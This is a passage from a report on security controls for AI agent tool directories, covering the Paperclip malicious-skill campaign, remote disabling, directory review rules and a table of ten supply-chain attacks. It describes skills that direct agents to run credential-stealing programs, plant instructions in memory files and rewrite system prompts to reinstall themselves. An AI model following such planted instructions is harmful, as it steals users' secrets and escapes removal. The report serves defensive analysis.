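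Zenity, which sells agent security, reported the skills in early August. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours, but the malicious instructions had already been public for about three weeks. Zenity warns that copies may remain in other repositories, in directories that collect skills from elsewhere, and on users' machines.

Researchers had caught the same attacker much sooner on PyPI, the Python registry, spotting one malicious package within two hours on July 13 and another within an hour on July 20. The first package sent stolen data to the same domain that the skills contacted. Vercel could have found the skills about 20 days earlier if it had received that domain through a shared list and searched its listed skills for it.

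#### What the 1.7 million installs count

The campaign's 1.7 million installs are the sum of the counters that skills.sh displayed for each skill, not a count of unique users. Several skills showed almost 300,000 installs each, so if the same users installed all the skills, the total could represent about 300,000 people, or fewer if some installed them more than once.

The total also includes installs from before July 11, when the skills were still clean. Installing a malicious skill did not by itself run the command in the setup guide. The agent was supposed to open that guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Zenity Labs does not know how many people were affected.

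The command downloaded its program from the attacker's server, so a company could block the domain to stop remaining copies from fetching it. This would not disable a copied skill that contained the whole program, and it could not recover credentials the attacker already had.

### Which installed agent tools an operator can disable

Agent tools have no common equivalent of Chrome's malware switch or Firefox's blocklist. What an operator can do depends on the tool:

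| Installed tool | Remote action available | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Copied skill | A directory can remove its own listing | Every copy elsewhere |
| Local tool server | The MCP Registry can delete its record, and a package registry can stop downloads | The installed program and the user's configuration |
| Claude Code plugin | The agent can uninstall delisted plugins, according to an unofficial copy of its source code | Files the plugin created elsewhere |
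| Remote connector | The AI company can refuse to contact the server from its cloud | Access the publisher holds to the user's other accounts |

A comment in *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of Claude Code's source, describes a routine that compares installed plugins with their marketplace's current list and automatically uninstalls any that are missing from it. An unofficial copy is weak evidence of what current versions do. If current versions work this way, whoever maintains a marketplace can remove plugins from its users' machines.

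A connector's directory listing is separate from users' connections to it. Anthropic says that when a publisher changes the address in a listing, existing connections keep using the old address and appear as custom connectors. Delisting a connector may therefore leave existing users connected. Anthropic could still block a malicious server for all users, because Claude contacts remote servers from Anthropic's cloud.

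Companies can act before a directory does, for example by restricting employees to an approved list of Claude desktop extensions, the packaged local servers described earlier.

### What a removed tool leaves behind

A skill can write instructions into files that agents load at startup, and Li and colleagues describe skills that write them into an agent's memory files. A line there such as "send finished reports to archive.example" could still take effect after the user deletes the skill.

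The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a skill that told the agent to rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives in each session) so that the agent would reinstall the skill if somebody deleted it. Another skill replaced Claude's built-in tool for creating skills with a copycat.

Malware may have run on a machine even if none remains on disk. One part of the Paperclip campaign deleted its downloaded program after 60 seconds. On a Mac or Linux machine, that program checked 127 file locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials, package registry tokens and other secrets. Zenity advises users to treat the agent and its machine as compromised if the program ran, and to replace any credentials it could have reached if they can't rule out that it ran.

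If Ana's agent had run it, the clean-up would involve more than deleting a folder:

1. Stop the agent, disconnect the machine, and keep the logs and suspicious files as evidence.
2. From a clean device, revoke the exposed keys and tokens, change passwords, and sign out of all existing sessions.
3. Look for things the thief may have added, such as new SSH keys, connected apps or package releases.
4. Rebuild the machine, or at least remove every copy of the skill and check the agent's memory, startup files and configuration, before giving it new credentials.

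Changing passwords on the infected machine could give the thief the new ones. Revoking tokens matters because many keep working after a password change.

Connectors need a similar check. When a user disconnects one, Anthropic deletes the tokens it holds. The user still has to go to the calendar or email service to revoke any token the publisher holds.

### Wrongful removal and the operator's power

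A company that can disable malware on every device can also disable software it dislikes, or make a mistake that affects millions of people at once. In August 2026, Google removed GoFullPage, a screenshot extension with more than 11 million users, and some users found their copies disabled. Android Authority's *Chrome just flagged a hugely popular extension as unsafe* (2026) reports that the Brave browser showed users a warning that the extension might be unsafe. Its developer said the cause was a copyright dispute and that Google was working with the team to restore it, and nothing in the report suggested malware.

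Operators also remove software to enforce decisions about their own products. On August 31, Google removed uBlock Origin and all other remaining Manifest V2 extensions from its store, according to CyberInsider. Google had announced the change long before, but removing a popular ad blocker raises the same conflict of interest as the earlier dispute over Manifest V3. For agent tools, Anthropic's terms allow it to remove software from its directories at any time and for any reason, without liability to the publisher.

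Warning developers before removing their extensions would prevent some mistakes, but it would also give a thief time to steal more. If Mozilla thinks a developer can fix a violation, it may ask for a response within three days. It usually blocks extensions without warning if the violation is intentional or severe. When a case is unclear, it puts users' security ahead of their choice to keep the extension. Soft blocks make that policy easier to defend because users can reverse them.

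Appeals let publishers challenge mistakes. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store* (2026), publishers have been able to appeal from their dashboard since April, and each appeal is linked to the decision it challenges. Previously they had to copy extension IDs and violation codes into a separate form. But Google's staff decide the appeals, which is a weak safeguard when Google has a commercial interest in the outcome.

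Public logs would let outsiders examine those decisions. Each entry could list the affected versions, the reason, the evidence and the result of any appeal. Among Chrome extensions that returned to the store, Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 that Google had labelled as malware at some point. Without a log, outsiders can't easily tell which of these Google had removed by mistake, which had been fixed, and which should have stayed out.

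Remote disabling is most justified for confirmed malware, because each hour of delay can expose more passwords and keys. In a copyright or policy dispute, the operator can take down the listing and leave installed copies running during an appeal. Agents should disable a malicious skill without deleting its folder, which may contain the user's edits and the evidence needed to work out what the skill stole.

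## Current directory rules tested against documented attacks

A directory can apply six controls to a tool: checks on the publisher, review before listing, review of updates, signing or pinning, enforced permissions, and removal. The main directories publish rules on many of these, and the rules differ most in what a publisher may change after approval.

### What the directories promise

#### Anthropic's connectors and plugins

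When a publisher submits a connector, Anthropic scans it automatically and by default lists it with a Community label. If Anthropic's systems flag the listing as highly useful, reviewers may later test each of its tools and mark it Verified. Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit" and that the tools can change afterwards.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Submitting to the Connectors Directory* limited remote server submissions to organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans. Anyone on a paid plan can now submit one. The policy requires publishers to control every address their software connects to, but Anthropic doesn't ask them to prove they own the domain.

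A publisher can add or rewrite a connector's tools by changing the server, without a new submission to Anthropic. Anthropic says a reviewer must approve a new tagline or icon on the listing page. The text given to the model may therefore change without the review required for the text shown to people. Anthropic promises "ongoing reviews" in its directory policy but gives no schedule.

Claude can run a connector's tools without asking if the publisher has labelled them read-only, and always asks about tools labelled destructive. A dishonest publisher could change a label after the review to avoid the permission prompt.

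Anthropic checks plugins more closely. The publisher must connect a GitHub account with write access to the plugin's repository. Anthropic then scans each new commit on the tracked branch and keeps serving the last published version if the new one fails. A reviewer reads any version the scan holds back. By default, a reviewer also publishes each version that passes, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the reviewer reads the files. Some publishers get a setting that publishes later versions automatically once they pass the scan.

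#### OpenAI's plugin directory

OpenAI runs one directory for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Publishers must verify their identity as an individual or a business. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* also requires a domain check for tool servers, in which the publisher places a secret token at a set address. The publisher also supplies a test account, a video, five tasks the plugin should complete and three it should refuse.

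After publication, changes to a plugin's skills need a new upload and another review. OpenAI scans the plugin's tool server daily and compares the tool definitions with the ones it approved. If a definition has changed, the old one stays in use until the new one passes automated checks.

If the publisher of the weather server added the instruction to send the user's home address, ChatGPT would keep giving the model the approved description while OpenAI checked the new one. In Claude, the new description could reach the model without being checked first.

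OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* explains that the company keeps a copy of each tool definition but not of the server's code, so changes to the code and to the tools' answers take effect immediately. However, a publisher must submit a new plugin to move the server to a different host. That rule would catch the kind of move that Kraishan found for 370 servers in the MCP Registry.

#### The MCP Registry, GitHub and Microsoft

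The official MCP Registry verifies names and leaves security scanning to others. Model Context Protocol (2025) tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but not servers with security flaws. Anyone can report a bad server by opening an issue. Removal usually means marking the entry "deleted", and each marketplace that copies the registry decides whether to drop it (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

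The registry's maintainers rely on package registries such as npm and on downstream catalogues such as GitHub's to examine servers more closely. GitHub (2025) launched its catalogue with a curated selection and announced plans for servers in the open registry to appear there automatically. If those servers were added without a further check, GitHub and the registry's maintainers would each be relying on the other to review them.

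GitHub also lets organisations set up their own registries, which they can host on Microsoft's Azure API Center or run themselves. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) compares such a registry to "a recommended vendor list". A separate policy can make the list compulsory in the VS Code editor.

#### ClawHub and DeepSeek

ClawHub scans skills before listing them and uses a language model to assess the results. Koc and colleagues describe signing as a proposed final step that ClawHub had not yet implemented in May 2026. DeepSeek's plugin store is only planned, so it has no record to test.

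In the table below, "promised" means the operator commits to applying a control to every listing, "optional" means somebody chooses whether to apply it, and "unstated" means the rules described above don't specify whether it applies. Published rules are evidence of an operator's commitments, not of how well it carries them out.

| Directory | Publisher checks | Review before listing | Review of updates | Signing or pinning | Enforced permissions | Remote disabling |
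|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic connectors | Promised: contact details, not domain ownership | Promised: automatic scan. Optional: human tests | Promised in general terms, with no schedule | Unstated | Promised: account scopes, where users sign in | Unstated for existing connections |
| Anthropic plugins | Promised: access to the repository | Promised: scan and a reviewer's approval | Promised: scan. Optional: human approval | Each scan covers one commit; signing unstated | Optional: Claude Code's sandbox | Optional: Anthropic may remove copies |
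| OpenAI plugins | Promised: identity, and domain for servers | Promised: scans and approval | Promised for skills and tool definitions, not server code | Promised: approved definitions stay in use. Signing unstated | Promised: account scopes, where users sign in | Optional: OpenAI may withdraw a plugin. Local copies unstated |
| MCP Registry | Promised: account or domain | No: left to others | No: left to others | Promised: version entries stay fixed, but not the code | No | No: can only mark or erase the entry |
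| GitHub MCP Registry | Unstated | Promised at launch: curated selection | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Organisation's own registry | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional: can block unlisted servers | Unstated |
| ClawHub | Unstated | Promised: scanners and a model | Promised: daily rescans | No: signing only proposed | Unstated | No: installed copies remain |

### Ten attacks against six controls

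In the next table, each control is assumed to work reasonably well. Update review means that a reviewer compares each new version with the previous one before release. Signing means that the publisher holds its own key, and pinning means that users receive only the approved version. Reviewers still sometimes miss malicious code, so a review that could have found an attack counts as limiting it.

| Attack | Publisher checks | Review before listing | Review of updates | Signing or pinning | Enforced permissions | Remote disabling |
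|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven | Nothing: genuine account | Nothing: clean when listed | Limits: two files differ | Stops: thief had no signing key | Nothing: product needs broad access | Limits: ends collection |
| Trust Wallet | Nothing: genuine API key | Nothing: clean when listed | Limits: new code is visible | Stops, if the signing key was stored elsewhere | Nothing: wallets handle seed phrases | Limits: stolen phrases still work |
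| The Great Suspender | Limits: reveals new owner | Nothing: clean when listed | Limits: outside script is visible | Limits: old version stays until next approval | Limits: users could refuse new access | Limits: came four months late |
| ShadyPanda | Nothing: no known change of owner | Nothing: seemed harmless | Limits: later code is visible | Limits: old version stays until next approval | Limits: less data in reach | Limits: ends collection |
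| Republished extensions | Limits: links repeat offenders | Limits: finds close copies | Nothing: bad from the start | Nothing: copies get valid signatures | Limits: less data in reach | Limits: new copies escape |
| ClawHavoc | Limits: few accounts, many skills | Limits: copies stand out | Nothing: bad from the start | Nothing: shows only origin | Limits: misses malware users install | Limits: malware stays behind |
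| AIR's test skill | Nothing: any account could pass | Limits: a person could check outside material | Nothing: package need not change | Nothing: covers only the package | Limits: can block unknown sites | Limits: ends further use |
| postmark-mcp | Stops, where rules bar unofficial tools | Nothing: first 15 versions clean | Limits: one new line | Limits: old version stays until next approval | Nothing: sending email is its job | Limits: copied emails are gone |
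| Repository takeover | Stops, if tied to the account, not its name | Nothing: clean when listed | Limits: new files are visible | Stops: new files don't match | Limits: less data in reach | Limits: ends further use |
| Plugin4Shell | Nothing: attacker owns the repository | Nothing: reviewed commit is clean | Nothing: swapped code skips review | Stops, if the agent compares hashes | Limits: sandbox confines the code | Limits: removes the plugin |

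Review before listing does not help against seven of the ten attacks, because the tool was clean when the reviewer saw it. It does help with the other three, the only three that signing and pinning don't address. A directory that reviews only new submissions would miss most of these attacks, but one that only pins versions would still distribute ClawHavoc.

Remote disabling can only limit the ten attacks, because someone has to discover an attack before the directory can disable the tool. Permissions fail in the three cases where the tool's ordinary job already gave it all the access the attacker wanted.

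The counts describe kinds of attack, not how often each occurs. All ten cases are well known, and the table can't include attacks that nobody has discovered. The entry for postmark-mcp also depends on where users found the package. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* bar tools that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to another company's service, and Anthropic requires publishers to own the service or have permission to use it. Neither rule applies when someone installs a package directly from npm.

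### An open index

An open index such as the MCP Registry is cheap to run and quick to join. The registry had just over 23,700 servers, according to Lebedel's *The MCP Registry*. Other directories can also copy names and versions from its records instead of collecting them again.

The directory would have stopped none of the ten attacks by itself, because it only checks names. Each user has to find out whether a server is safe.

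The Model Context Protocol registry's maintainers say that agents should go through marketplaces that can add their own checks, instead of using the registry directly. An open index works well for supplying those marketplaces with records, but it is a poor place for people to choose tools.

OX Security argues in The Hacker News that MCP marketplaces have nothing like Bouncer, the automated scanner that Google ran on Android apps in 2012. That is a fair description of the official registry, but it is too strong as a claim about all directories, because OpenAI and Anthropic both scan submissions.

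### An index with automatic scanning

Scanning adds a short delay that few publishers would mind. OpenAI warns them that skill scans can take up to two hours. ClawHub's scanners and Anthropic's Community label both let almost anyone publish while filtering out some of the worst submissions.

Of the attacks in the table, scanning would help most against ClawHavoc and republished extensions, because the attackers reused text or code. It would help least against AIR's skill, which passed every scanner AIR tried. A scanner that checks new files could also catch a repository takeover if the attacker delivered known malware.

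False alarms are the larger problem. If ClawHub had blocked every skill that its automated review flagged as suspicious in May, it would have lost more than a third of its catalogue.

Automatic scanning is a sensible minimum for any directory, and it may be enough for a tool that can do little harm. But it is too weak to be the only protection for a tool that reads private files or sends messages.

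### What human review would cost

Suppose people reviewed all 67,453 skills in the ClawHub dataset and spent half an hour on each. That would take about 33,700 hours, or some 19 working years of 1,800 hours. The dataset also allows estimates for narrower reviews:

| Skills that people review | Number | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67,453 | 33,727 | 18.7 |
| Flagged by at least one scanner | About 35,600 | 17,800 | 9.9 |
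| Automated "suspicious" verdict | 25,504 | 12,752 | 7.1 |
| Automated "malicious" verdict | 206 | 103 | 0.06 |

These figures cover one reading of each skill. If every skill changed once a year and a reviewer needed ten minutes to compare the versions, updates would add about 11,200 hours of work a year, enough for six more full-time reviewers.

The cost of the full first review is less daunting than the hours it would take. At an assumed $60 an hour, the review would cost about $2 million, or $30 a skill. A large AI company could pay that, but the MCP Registry, a community project whose maintainers describe their capacity for moderation as limited, probably could not.

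Half an hour may also be too little for a skill with long scripts and more than a page of advice on writing style needs. Human reviewers could first read the most-used tenth of a directory's skills, which would take under two working years. But an attacker can promote a skill before reviewers get to it, as AIR did with an advertisement. The directory should therefore review a skill before recommending it, rather than after it becomes popular.

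### A curated directory with review of updates

A directory that reviews both submissions and updates can act on nine of the ten attacks. The exception, Plugin4Shell, needs a fix in the agent. No other public regime covers as many of them, but the protection depends on what counts as an update.

Among the current rules for tool servers, OpenAI's come closest to stopping these attacks, because a new description can't replace an approved one until it passes review. The rules would also have kept the model from seeing the descriptions that productivity-suite added after three calls until they had been checked. They would not have caught the malicious line in postmark-mcp if it had run on the publisher's own server, because OpenAI doesn't have that code.

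By default, a plugin update that passes Anthropic's scan isn't released until someone presses "Publish" in Anthropic's portal. This stops an attacker who has taken over the plugin's GitHub repository, but not the publisher's Claude account, from releasing a malicious commit. Publishers may be tempted to turn on automatic publishing, which removes this protection.

Review can delay updates. OpenAI gives no estimate of review times for new submissions or updates and asks publishers not to request faster treatment. In *Issues publishing plugin*, a developer complains that Cursor's directory had not picked up new versions of a plugin and that the problem was still not fixed after almost two months. One complaint is not enough to establish typical waits, and a technical fault may have caused this delay. Still, a two-month wait for a security fix could do more harm than the review prevents.

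The failure of OpenAI's earlier plugin store is weak evidence that strict review drives developers away. The store required review and closed within about a year, but Li and colleagues attribute its low adoption to other limits. Plugin authors needed programming skills, and plugins could only call remote services and could not describe longer procedures.

### An organisation's own approved list

A company can be stricter than a public directory because it needs far fewer tools. It also knows which ones its staff will combine, so it can refuse to let one agent use both a calendar reader and an email sender without a data-flow rule.

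Suppose a company approves 40 tools and spends two hours on each first review. Each tool has two updates a month, and each update takes 15 minutes to check. In the first year, the company would spend 80 hours on initial reviews and 240 on updates, a little under a fifth of one person's working year.

Pinning versions would let the company delay updates. If it waited three days before approving ordinary updates, it would have avoided the malicious versions of both Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet. Security fixes would need faster approval, as they would in a store.

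The list has this effect only if it is compulsory. GitHub's policy lets an organisation merely recommend the servers in its registry, in which case employees can connect to others. Anthropic says that members of Claude's Team plan who lack permission to add a directory connector can send a request to an Owner. This lets the company decide on each request, but it gains little if the Owner approves them all.

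Companies also face practical problems. GitHub suggests that they can copy the MCP Registry's software and run it themselves, but the Model Context Protocol project says the software isn't designed for that and offers no support. Employees who wait too long for a tool may run it on a personal account, where the company can't see it.

Separate lists also waste effort. If 1,000 companies each spent 80 hours reviewing the same 40 tools, they would use 80,000 hours, more than twice the time needed to read every skill in the ClawHub dataset once. Companies would do better to start from a curated directory that publishes what it checked, then add their own limits for sensitive data.

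This is the strongest of the four regimes for an organisation with staff to maintain it, but it offers nothing to individuals, who have to rely on a public directory.

### Does gatekeeping favour large publishers?

Every check takes a larshare of a small publisher's resources. A large company has a lawyer to write the privacy policy and an employee to record the video. Some rules also directly favour established businesses. OpenAI accepts servers that use a different address for each customer only from trusted developers with whom it has an "established relationship". Anthropic ranks connectors by how many accounts have contacted them in the past 30 days, which helps products that already have many users.

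The ban on unofficial connectors would have excluded postmark-mcp, which is a benefit. But it also excludes a hobbyist who builds an honest tool for a service that has no connector of its own, and a publisher's lack of affiliation with a company is not evidence of bad intent.

The operator's own interests are a more serious concern. Under OpenAI's guidelines, plugins should do things that OpenAI's products can't already do. A company can use this kind of rule to reject a plugin that competes with one of its own features, for reasons unrelated to security.

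Anthropic partly addresses the objection by charging no listing fee, requiring no negotiated agreement and offering no faster review track. OpenAI lets individuals publish under their own names. Users can also add unlisted servers to Claude as custom connectors, which lets small publishers, but also impostors, reach them without a listing.

Directories could reduce the burden further by matching checks to what a tool can do. A public weather lookup that needs no account could pass with a scan and a domain check, while a tool that sends email would get human review no matter who published it. Operators could also separate commercial rules from security rules and give the reason for each rejection. Both companies let publishers appeal, but each hears the appeals against its own decisions.

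With those changes, the objection is a reason to design the checks better rather than drop them, because small publishers also lose when impostors make users afraid of unfamiliar names.

### Labels that promise too much

A tick beside a tool's name may persuade people to grant access they would otherwise refuse. Urban VPN Proxy had Google's Featured badge while it was collecting conversations. Anthropic explains the limits of its Verified label on a help page, but many users will see only the tick.

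Removing labels would not solve this, because people would judge quality by stars and download counts instead, which are worse guides. A better label would give its scope and date, for example "Tool descriptions checked on December 3, 2026; server code not inspected". Like the Featured badge, it should lapse when the tool changes.

Anthropic shows users a reminder on Community connectors that nobody has reviewed the connector in depth. But if most connectors in the directory carry that reminder, people may click through it as they do with permission prompts. The directory could save its strongest warning for Community tools that can send data out or delete it.
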